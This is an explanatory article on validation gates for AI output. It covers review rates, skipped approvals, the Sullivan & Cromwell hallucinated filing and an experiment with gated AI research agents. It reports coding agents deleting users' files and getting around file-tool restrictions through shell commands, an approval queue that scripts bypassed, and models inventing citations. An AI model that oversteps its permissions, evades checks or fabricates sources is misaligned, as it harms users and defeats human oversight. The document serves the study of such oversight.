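# Validation gates for AI-generated work: skipped review, self-approval and independent reviewers

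## What a validation gate is and how much error it lets through

A validation gate is a point in a workflow where output must pass a check, by a person or a program, before the next step can begin. Gates are much older than AI, but they are now a common way to put AI-generated work to use. Programmers read a model's code before adding it to the product, and lawyers read a model's draft before filing it in court. They check because AI output tends to look right whether or not it is. In *Automation and Validation*, Cook describes such results as plausible by construction, and argues that an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable to anyone who can identify the other 10%, which is the purpose of a gate.

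The producer is whoever made the output, whether a model, a person, or both together. The reviewer examines the output. The approver has the authority to let it pass, and may be someone other than the reviewer. For example, a junior lawyer can check every citation in a brief that a partner then signs. Reviewers miss some errors, so a gate lowers the error rate but not to zero. How much error remains depends on how many wrong outputs arrive at the gate, how many outputs reach the reviewer, and how many of the wrong ones the reviewer notices.

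### The parts of a gate

A working gate needs an output, a criterion, a reviewer and some means of enforcement.

A reviewer's approval has to apply to one specific version of the output. GitHub, a site where programmers store code and review changes, has an optional setting for this. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that the site records exactly which changes a reviewer approved. If the changes later differ, the approval lapses and the work waits until someone approves it again. Otherwise, a producer could get approval for one version and ship another. This can cause problems even without bad intent, because a late correction can break a working program.

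The criterion states what the output must satisfy. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, an IBM paper on formal code inspection, Fagan (1976) gave each stage of programming its own exit criteria and held that a checkpoint without them is "too negotiable to be useful". One criterion required programmers to have correctly fixed every error known at the end of the inspection. A precise criterion can still be the wrong one. Cook looked into collision-avoidance software that had been formally proved correct. The proof covered two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, and Cook remarks that nobody would need the software under those conditions. Sometimes the producer can change the criterion. GitHub says its AI reviewer reads its custom instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change. A change can therefore rewrite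 part of the standard that the reviewer will apply to it.

The reviewer compares the output with the criterion and reaches a verdict, and enforcement makes the next step depend on that verdict. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, writes that a gate that cannot change execution "records assent and nothing more". Jarmak had built a queue to hold certain AI agent actions until a person approved them. An audit then found scripts that bypassed the queue when a component was missing, so the system could report an approval even though the action had not gone through the person.

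For human reviewers, Jarmak borrows four conditions from a framework by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer must be able to stop or change the action, get the evidence in time, and decide without a forced default or an unmanageable queue, and must intend to do the job. Jarmak notes that the framework has not been empirically validated, but a team can test each condition on its own gate, for instance by rejecting a piece of work and checking whether it goes ahead anyway.

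This design draws on two older practices, separation of duties and formal software inspection. Accountants have long divided a transaction among several people, so that whoever requests a payment cannot also approve it. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US audit office's framework for safeguarding public resources, gives priority to controls that prevent a problem over those that discover it later, and lists segregation of duties among the control activities that managers design. In computer security, according to Purdue University's *Integrity* lecture, Clark and Wilson argued in 1987 that businesses worry more about improper changes to data than about secrecy, and that even an authorised user must be unable to make certain changes. Separation of duties is now control AC-5 in the US standards institute's catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53.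 That catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, tells organisations to identify the duties that need separate people and to set access rights accordingly, which makes it harder for anyone to abuse their privileges without an accomplice. With formal inspection, Fagan wanted to find honest mistakes early, when they took less work to fix, and he advised choosing the moderator from an unrelated project to preserve objectivity. A gate for AI output takes the division of labour from accounting and the exit criteria from inspection. Most of what it has to stop is honest error, and a second person helps with that only by noticing what the producer missed.

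### Advice, monitoring and signatures

Much of what is called review lacks one of the four parts; advice, for example, lacks enforcement. The UK Ministry of Justice tells its developers that comments from Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, do not replace human review, security review or testing, and that developers should judge for themselves whether each suggestion applies. Such comments may well improve the code, but a developer can ignore all of them and still proceed, so they don't limit what gets through.

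Monitoring after release can find the same errors, but later. A hospital that audits last month's AI-written letters will learn how many were wrong, but patients will already have read them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates monitoring (awareness of a system's outputs and risks) from intervention (the opportunity and means to stop, override or modify those outputs). A gate combines the two before release, when stopping an output still prevents the harm.

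An approval given without an examination is harder to recognise from outside, because the enforcement works and the log looks complete. Jarmak distinguishes mechanical gates, which block an action until some condition holds, from attentional gates, which present evidence to a person and require a decision. A mechanical gate can enforce a condition that has little to do with quality, and a person at an attentional gate can click approve without reading anything. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly warns that adding a human to an automated decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes. A review has been skipped when output moves on without the required examination, even if someone recorded an approval.

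### Programs, models and people as reviewers

A deterministic program returns the same verdict every time it examines the same output under the same conditions, but it can check only what someone has stated exactly. Cook's simplest example is a consistency check, such as whether the inputs to a transaction equal its outputs. An output that fails such a check is wrong, though one that passes may be wrong too. Some problems also come with a certificate, which is extra evidence that makes an answer easy to verify. For example, finding the factors of a large number may take enormous computation, but multiplying them to check the answer takes almost none. Proof assistants such as Lean, which are among the most demanding checks, examine every step of a mathematical proof and reject an AI's proof if it is faulty. Cook thinks an error in the proof assistant itself is much less likely than a proof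 of the wrong statement.

An AI model can check things that nobody has turned into an exact rule, such as whether a summary is fair to its source or whether a change to a program fits how the rest of the program works. Its verdict is a judgement and can be wrong. A human reviewer can also be wrong and takes far more time, but may know things about the purpose of the work that aren't in the files, and an organisation can hold a person responsible.

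Jarmak recommends starting with exact checks, which apply fixed rules to catch clear violations, then adding a model with a written rubric for cases that depend on context, and a named person to give the final verdict. Jarmak would add a more elaborate AI agent only where the order of events matters. This recommendation is an engineering judgement, and Jarmak found no study that tests the ordering directly. The ordering makes practical sense because people need not spend time looking for faults that a program catches.

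All of these reviewers can check a single code change. Suppose a developer asks Copilot's coding agent to fix a bug in a billing program. The agent writes the fix and opens a pull request, a proposed change that waits for review before anyone merges it into the code base. By default, the project's automated workflows don't run until a person inspects the change and presses a button to start them. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that workflows may have access to sensitive secrets. This inspection is a small gate whose only criterion is that the change is safe to run.

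The next form of review is testing, which is deterministic. If the project's administrators have made the tests required status checks, GitHub blocks the merge until they pass. A check also counts as passing if its status is "skipped" or "neutral". Unless the administrators tie a check to one app, any person or integration with write permission can set its status.

Copilot's code review, a separate function from the coding agent, can then read the change. It usually comments within 30 seconds, rating each problem's severity as high, medium or low. By default, these comments are only advice. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to count Copilot's approval toward the number a project requires (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off unless an administrator turns it on, and they can limit it to chosen parts of the code. It doesn't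 make Copilot any better at finding faults.

GitHub does not count the approval of the developer who asked Copilot for a change, so where a project requires approvals, someone else must approve it. After the merge, a project can add a second gate before release. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes a rule that makes a deployment wait for a required reviewer. A project can name up to six people or teams, any one of whom can approve the deployment, and can bar whoever started the deployment from approving it. By default, administrators can bypass both the merge rules and the release rules, but a project can remove that privilege. Once the repaired program is running, the project relies on monitoring.

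### Four outcomes and three rates

Any review can end in four ways. If the output is wrong, the reviewer can flag it (a catch) or pass it (a miss). If the output is correct, the reviewer can pass it, as intended, or flag it (a false alarm). The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, and the miss rate is the share that the reviewer passes. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags. The catch rate and the false-alarm rate have no fixed sum because their denominators differ.

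This way of counting comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to describe how an observer tells a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The theory separates sensitivity from response bias, while a catch rate alone combines them. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) defines sensitivity as the ability to distinguish target from noise, and explains that response bias depends on where the observer sets the threshold for acting. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious but no more perceptive will catch more errors and raise more false alarms.

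The theory can quantify that trade-off if we assume that each output gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion, and that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct outputs and one for wrong outputs. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in units of their width. It equals z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A reviewer with a 60% catch rate and a 10% false-alarm rate has a d′ of about 1.5. If the same reviewer lowers the threshold for flagging an output until the false-alarm rate reaches 30%, the catch rate rises to about 84%, but a team that reports only the catch rate omits that the false-alarm rate has tripled.

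### A gate with 1,000 outputs

In this example, the reviewer with the 60% catch rate and 10% false-alarm rate checks 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are seriously wrong.

| | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Reviewer passes | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Before the gate 5% of the outputs were wrong. Of the 875 that pass, 20 are wrong, or about 2.3%. The gate has cut the error rate by a little more than half, somewhat less than the 60% catch rate might suggest, because the false alarms also take 95 good outputs out of the stream. If p is the share of wrong outputs at the start, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the error rate among the outputs that pass is

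p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The calculation excludes the flagged outputs. If the producer fixed every error in those 125 and they then passed, 20 of the 1,000 outputs, or 2%, would still be wrong. Repeated submission can also let more errors through, because each attempt gives a wrong output another chance to pass.

About three in four of the 125 flags are false alarms, although the reviewer wrongly flags only one correct output in ten. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces more flags than the real errors do. Jarmak advises teams to translate a reviewer's rates into the number of cases that people will have to handle. For example, with the lower threshold for flagging, only about 8 errors escape, but the number of flags grows from 125 to roughly 327, of which 285 are false alarms.

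Suppose 30% of the outputs skip review at random. The 15 errors among those 300 outputs all escape. The reviewer sees the other 35 errors, catches 21 and misses 14, so 29 errors escape in total instead of 20. If a share s of the outputs skips review at random and the reviewer's catch rate is c, the gate stops (1 − s) × c of the errors, here 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors but sees only 70% of the work stops as many as one who catches 42% and sees all of it. Real skipping is seldom random. Fewer than 29 errors escape if people skip review for the safest outputs, but the number could be higher if they skip whatever is too long to read.

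### Why an approval rate cannot replace a catch rate

The reviewer in the example approves 87.5% of the outputs. That figure is easy to collect, since the software records every approval, but it doesn't measure the catch rate. Someone who read nothing and rejected one output in eight at random would, on average, have the same approval rate, catch 12.5% of the errors, and leave the error rate at 5%. An 87.5% approval rate is consistent with any catch rate from 0% to 100%, because the reviewer could catch all 50 errors and wrongly flag 75 correct outputs, or catch none and wrongly flag 125.

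A change in the approval rate is also hard to interpret. The rate may rise because the producer has improved or because the reviewers are tired. Jarmak notes that reviewers under queue pressure may approve familiar actions quickly. Jarmak also describes a person who approves every database query, but only after correcting it. The approval rate is then 100%, even though the system that wrote the queries would repeat a material error every time if it worked alone.

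Measuring a catch rate requires counting all the wrong outputs, including those the reviewer missed, which the gate doesn't record. Fagan called the catch rate of an inspection its "error detection efficiency" and defined it as the errors found by the inspection divided by the total errors in the product before it. In an example, Fagan estimated the total by adding up the errors found in inspection, in later testing and in the first six months of use. This method takes months, and it overstates the catch rate if any errors remain undiscovered.

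Another option is to have an expert re-examine a sample of the outputs that passed. Jarmak rightly recommends sampling unflagged as well as flagged cases, but errors are rare among outputs that have passed a gate. In the example, 100 passed outputs would contain only two or three wrong ones. Jarmak similarly describes a sample with two defects, where missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

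Planted errors get around this difficulty. A planted error is a mistake that a tester puts into an output to see whether the reviewer finds it. The tester knows how many there are, so the denominator is exact, and can plant enough of them to get a usable estimate. If a reviewer finds 60 out of 100, the true catch rate for errors of that kind probably lies between about 50% and 70%. The test also needs correct outputs, or a reviewer who flags everything would get a perfect score. And it needs a way to remove the planted errors that the reviewer misses before they reach anyone.

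*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but potentially ineffective, and empirical testing, which takes a lot of resources. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer exists and has the power to refuse work, but it can't measure the 60% used in the calculation above. Testing the reviewer with planted errors can, provided the errors resemble the mistakes the producer really makes. A reviewer who spots every planted misspelling may still miss an invented court case.

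## Skipped review and the errors that follow

A catch rate applies only to work that a reviewer examines. Errors in work that skips review get through, however skilled the reviewer is. People skip review in three ways, and each leaves different evidence.

The simplest way to skip review is never to invoke the gate. A developer merges a change without asking for a review, or a script reaches a database by a route the gate doesn't cover. No approval exists in either case, so an auditor can count the skipped reviews by comparing the finished work with the list of approvals.

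Someone can also set the gate, usually once in a settings menu, to approve a whole class of work automatically. The software then approves each item without examining it. This may be sensible for low-risk work, and an auditor can find it by reading the settings. Approval by an AI reviewer is different because the AI examines each output, however well or badly.

A person can also approve an output without examining it. The log entry is the same either way, so researchers have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the reviewer wrote anything, or on what people admit in interviews.

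### Human review at a company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence on how review changes as AI output grows comes from one mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The engineers reached it in the tenth month, when the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

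| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle.

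The number of pull requests merged without human review grew faster than their share, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to roughly 99, about nine times as many. Reviewers were not doing less work in total, since the number of pull requests that received a written comment also rose, from about 39 to 65 on the same scale. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

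A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it, since a small, correct fix may leave nothing to add. But reviewers normally write down the faults they find. The share of pull requests with comments, which fell by nearly half, is therefore a rough upper limit on how often human reviewers could have corrected anything.

Volume explains the decline better than lax review of AI-written code, which does not seem to be the cause. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Those with the AI label were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge rose during 2025, peaking near 66 hours. It fell in early 2026, mainly because more pull requests avoided the slow queue. For those that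 still received a human review with comments, the 90th percentile stayed around 73 hours, compared with about 63 before the rise. Late in the study the company also began to route some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

It is much less clear whether more errors escaped. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that these measures don't capture defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. A developer also has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it. Automated review expanded in the same months, so it may have caught some of the errors that people no longer looked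 for. The company gave its developers unlimited AI budgets and a public target, so the speed of the change there may not be typical.

### Why people stop reading approval prompts

A coding agent often asks its user for permission before it edits a file or runs a command. Each request is a small validation gate, where the user reviews the action and decides whether to approve it. One session can involve hundreds of actions, so these gates are easy to study and tempting to turn off.

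*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of them, the agent had done confirmed harm, such as deleting a user's documents. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any damage. The researchers judged that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of the 290.

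In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, which some programmers call "YOLO mode". One user of Cursor, a coding tool, disabled its delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The protection stayed off after that task, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

In 31 reports the user did get a prompt, but it gave too little information for a real decision. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The user can read every word of that prompt and still not have examined the thing that matters. (The two counts add up to more than 105 because some reports involve both.)

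Some agents avoided the gate altogether, even though the user had not skipped any review. In 77 reports, restrictions on an agent's built-in file tools did not apply to commands it ran through the command line. If the user's settings blocked the agent from reading a file with a built-in tool, it could still print the file from the command line.

These numbers don't measure how risky automatic approval is. People report the sessions that caused damage and not the ones that went fine, so nobody knows how many users ran agents in this mode without harm. Skipped review was also not the only cause, since mistakes by the model contributed to 168 of the reported incidents and failures in the software around it contributed to 218. The reports are better evidence of how serious the damage can be. Among those where the outcome was known, 40% involved a loss that the user could not fully recover.

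*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of software practitioners, is the best source on why users approve so freely. The researchers interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default (the answers overlap). A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers think the last figure is probably too low.

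Interview participants gave several reasons for skipping review. One worried about permissions at first but eventually "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests. Another, who had three hours to deliver something, described testing the code without reading any of it and shipping it if it worked. A third complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. People also relax when the agent has been reliable before, or when it runs in an isolated environment where it can do little damage.

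But they are more careful with some requests than others. In the survey, 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 62% said they would never grant access to sensitive data. Being selective helps only if people can tell which requests are dangerous, and the uninformative prompts that Zhong and colleagues found make that harder.

Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its prompts. An approval rate doesn't show how carefully users reviewed what they approved.

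An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues also describe, comes closer to linking skipped review to errors because the researcher knew which requests should have been refused. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached. Even this experiment can't distinguish people who didn't read the requests from those who read them and judged wrongly, and how often careful readers miss errors is a separate question.

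Fewer and better prompts might help. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts or rejects them together at the end. It interrupts the user only for sensitive accesses, including those that nobody can undo, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents detected and reversed the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. Rejecting them depends on the user reading the final list, which a tired person can also accept without looking.

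### The Sullivan & Cromwell filing

Professional firms usually have a written rule that someone must check AI output, and a second person reviews the work before the firm sends it out. In April 2026, both safeguards failed at Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most profitable law firms in the world.

On 9 April, Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Group companies. The motion contained AI hallucinations, although the firm already had an AI policy telling its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to City AM's *Elite law firm apologises for AI 'hallucinations' in bankruptcy case*. Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026) reports that the firm later admitted its lawyers had not followed that policy. Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell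 apologises to US court for filing errors* reports that the firm admitted its ordinary review also failed to detect the errors before filing.

Opposing counsel at Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors. The motion quoted words that do not appear in the relevant chapter of the US Bankruptcy Code, misquoted or misidentified several decisions, and cited a case that did not exist.

Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring practice, learned of the errors on the evening of Thursday 16 April. In a letter to Judge Martin Glenn two days later, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) acknowledged that the errors included AI hallucinations and attached a schedule correcting each error. The firm also rechecked all its other filings in the matter. It found no further errors that it believed AI had caused, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*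 (2026).

The first failure is a clear case of skipped review, because the lawyers did not do the verification the policy required. The second is harder to classify, because the firm has not disclosed which lawyers were responsible and the public accounts do not describe what the second reviewer did. "Failed to detect" suggests that someone looked and missed the errors, but Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) says that the firm did not properly review the citations.

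The nature of the errors favours the second reading. An attentive lawyer can miss a subtle misstatement of a precedent, but anyone who looked up every citation would at least have discovered that one of the cases didn't exist. The second reviewer may well have read the argument carefully and trusted the citations.

Opposing counsel had every reason to look up the citations, but firms shouldn't count on opponents to check their citations. Part of the motion asked for *ex parte* relief, a court order made without first hearing the other side. A judge may act on such a request before any opponent reads the document.

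The case continued without much interruption. On 22 April, four days after the letter, the judge allowed the liquidators to start gathering information in the United States, according to Law360's *Prince Global Holdings Limited and Paul Pretlove*. The US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York lists Sullivan & Cromwell as counsel in both its *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief* and its later *Memorandum Opinion Recognizing the BVI Proceedings as Foreign Main Proceedings*. The court granted that recognition for 30 companies on 11 June, according to the firm's *S&C Represents Joint Provisional Liquidators of Prince Group in Global Recovery Efforts* (2026). The court does not appear to have sanctioned the firm.

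Other lawyers have paid more. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York federal judge who imposed case-terminating sanctions over a lawyer's false AI citations, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. In Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the third, who was local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors. His approval was on the record, though he had had little time to examine the filing.

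### An experiment with and without gates

We can't see from any of these cases what would have happened if someone had reviewed the work properly. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried to find out in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, using a system called HLER in which AI agents carry out an economics study, from choosing the question to finishing the manuscript.

The system ran in two versions, both using Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the gated version, a person had to approve the research question, then the identification strategy (the reasoning for treating a statistical association as cause and effect), and finally publication. Fixed code prepared the data and calculated the estimates in this version. In the ungated version, the model wrote that code itself, and each stage passed its work straight to the next without any gate.

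The main comparison used 200 of the experiment's 280 runs, 100 for each version, spread equally over four datasets. Three experts in economics or quantitative social science judged every run on three criteria, and the majority decided. The experts were not told which version had produced each run.

| Share of runs | Gates and fixed code | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible with the available data | 83% | 37% |
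| Credible identification strategy | 65% | 31% |
| Results, text and references consistent | 78% | 29% |
| Counted as a critical failure | 16% | 72% |

With 100 runs per version, chance can't plausibly explain a gap between 16% and 72%. The kinds of failure also differed, with invented references and other fabrications the main fault in 21 ungated runs but only 3 gated ones. The gap was widest, 16% against 88%, on a population register from Qing-dynasty China that the model had probably seen little of in training. But with 25 runs per version on each dataset, the differences between datasets are only suggestive.

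The cause of the improvement is less certain, because the two versions differed in both their gates and their code. Information about the dataset may also matter. In *HLER*, an earlier paper on the same system, Zhu and Wang (2026) found that 87% of the questions the model proposed were feasible when it first received an audit and a statistical profile of the dataset, compared with 41% when it received neither. Those figures are close to the 83% and 37% in the table, but they were measured before a human had chosen among the questions. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since the later experiment kept the prompts of the shared reasoning agents identical in both versions.

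#### Refusals counted as successes

The 16% also depends on how the researchers scored refusals. If the person at a gate declined to approve a study because of a flaw, Zhu and colleagues counted the run as a success in containing a failure. This is reasonable as far as it goes, since a gate is meant to stop bad work, but it means the 16% measures how often a defective study got through, not how often the system produced one.

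In the table, identification was not credible in 35 of the 100 gated runs, yet only 16 runs counted as failures. At least 19 runs therefore failed a criterion without counting as failures, presumably because someone at a gate had refused them. At most 65 gated runs met all three criteria, compared with 28 ungated runs. The true number depends on how far the three kinds of fault overlapped, but they overlapped almost completely in the ungated runs, so it is probably close to 65. More than doubling the number of sound studies is still a large improvement, but it is smaller than the drop in the failure rate from 72% to 16% makes it look.

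If refusals do explain those 19 runs, at most 81 studies passed the final gate, and 16 of them (about 20% or more) had a critical defect. The gates would also have stopped at least 19 of the 35 or more defective runs, or at least 54%.

Zhu and colleagues do not report how many studies the gatekeepers refused, or how many of those the experts thought were sound. Without a false-alarm rate, a gatekeeper who refused every study would look perfect. The scoring may also have weakened the blinding. Only the gated version could produce a record that ended in a refusal, so an expert who read one could tell which version it came from.

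#### The effect of the gates alone

To separate the effect of the gates from that of the fixed code, the researchers ran another 80 studies on two of the datasets, with 20 runs for each combination. The last column gives the probability, from Fisher's exact test on their counts, of a gap at least this large if the gates made no difference.

| Failed runs | With gates | Without gates | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
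| Fixed code | 4 of 20 (20%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 0.48 |
| Code written by the model | 9 of 20 (45%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 0.20 |
| Both rows combined | 13 of 40 (33%) | 21 of 40 (53%) | 0.11 |

In both rows the gated runs failed less often, but neither difference is distinguishable from chance. Even with a less conservative test, the p-value for the combined rows is about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The data are compatible with anything from a very slight increase in the failure rate to a fall of about 41 percentage points.

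The evidence for the fixed code is stronger. Of the 40 runs that used it, 11 failed, compared with 23 of the 40 in which the model wrote its own (p ≈ 0.01). The full system also failed less often than the version with neither feature (4 failures against 14, p = 0.004).

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the gates and the fixed code appear to contribute independently. That seems right for the fixed code, but for the gates it is a reasonable guess that the experiment was too small to confirm. They would have needed roughly 140 runs per combination, instead of 20, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 35% to 20%. They also suggest, more cautiously, that the two features work better together than their separate effects would predict. The extra benefit is 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 21, so it could easily be noise.

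These modest estimates have two further problems. The scoring rule for refusals favours the gated runs, because a run without gates could not refuse anything. Also, in the main experiment, only the gated version had AI approval agents, which were attached to the gates. If the smaller experiment switched these on and off with the gates, some of the benefit could come from the agents rather than the people.

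One published case shows how fixed code, AI reviewers and a human decision can work together. The system proposed to test whether a Chinese rural health insurance scheme had reduced inflammation by comparing rural residents with urban ones. This method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the scheme. The proposal passed the first gate, but the fixed code then automatically ran a check showing that the groups had already been diverging before the scheme began. The AI reviewers understated the problem in early drafts and only later treated it as fatal. The person at the final gate refused publication because of the check's result.

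#### Who sat at the gates

Zhu and colleagues call the person at the gates the "human PI", meaning the principal investigator who leads a study. They do not say who filled this role, how many people did, or whether they belonged to the research team. The earlier paper, which described 14 runs and only two gates, mentions one unnamed "human researcher" who chose the question in each run.

This matters because gatekeepers always know that the gate is on. Someone who designed the system or hoped it would work might examine each study far more closely than a busy economist would in ordinary use. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how long the gatekeepers spent on a decision, what they looked at, or whether two of them would have agreed. The gates may therefore have worked as well as they did because the gatekeepers were unusually attentive. The reviewers at He's company,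 with twice as many pull requests each, found that attention the hardest condition to meet.

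## Whether human reviewers catch model errors

Reviewers who do examine the work still miss errors. Several research teams have measured this by planting errors in material that people believed came from an AI. Reviewers caught from about 20% to 82% of the errors. Most of that range came from a single experiment, because some of its errors took much more knowledge to recognise than others.

### Wrong digits and broken rules

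In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures from companies' greenhouse-gas reports. Each screen showed a table and a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, such as the company's direct emissions in 2020. Participants marked the value as correct or incorrect. The researchers had in fact chosen the values themselves, without an AI, and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made in the same task. Everyone saw the same ten tables, but only the last seven counted toward the scores. Four of those seven values were wrong.

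In the preprint by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), participants caught 82% of the values with a slip such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell, such as one for another year or category of emissions. But they caught only 31% of the values that broke the rules for a valid figure (it must cover the whole company, for example), even though they were given the rules in a tutorial and again on every screen. Lack of knowledge also caused false alarms. On one table, 79% of participants rejected a correct value from the AI. Recognising that it was correct required knowing that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity.

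A reviewer's overall catch rate therefore depends on the mix of errors in the work. If half of a model's errors were wrong digits and half were broken rules, these participants would catch about 56% of them. If nine in ten were broken rules, they would catch 36%. A model that copied digits perfectly but misapplied the rules would make fewer errors, yet the same reviewers would catch a smaller share of them.

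Beck and colleagues also varied three conditions at random. In the first three tables, half the participants saw only correct values and half saw only wrong ones. Half of all participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they were among the most accurate 10%. Neither condition made a meaningful difference. The third condition was whether participants who flagged a value also had to type the correct one. This requirement reduced the number of flags, and Beck and colleagues emphasize in the published abstract that people accepted more wrong values as a result. But these participants also rejected fewer correct values. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and there was no difference in a regression with further controls. The extra typing seems to have raised participants' threshold for flagging a value without much effect on their ability to tell wrong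 values from correct ones.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, and attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The sceptics also raised more false alarms, but this reduced their accuracy only slightly because more than half of the scored values were wrong. If sceptics caught 10 percentage points more of the errors and wrongly flagged 5 points more of the correct values, their accuracy would be about 3.6 points higher than other people's with the experiment's mix, but about 4.3 points lower at a gate where 5% of outputs are wrong. An organisation might still prefer sceptical reviewers if a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm.

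### Physicians and drafted messages

Professionals miss errors in their own field too, not just non-specialists like the participants in that experiment. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, Biro and colleagues tested 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area in 2025. In a simulation, each physician reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and could edit them before "sending" them.

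Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts that contained errors. One misspelled a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

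At least 13 of the 20 physicians (65%) missed each error, and on average they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% submitted each faulty draft unedited, so at least a fifth edited each one but left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer has caught the important errors.

Primary care physicians know the warning signs of a blood clot, so ignorance probably doesn't explain most of these misses. They may not have been looking for those signs in a reply that read well. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes similar misplaced confidence in an experiment where 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking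 for evidence that could expose a particular fault.

### Experts who checked an AI judge

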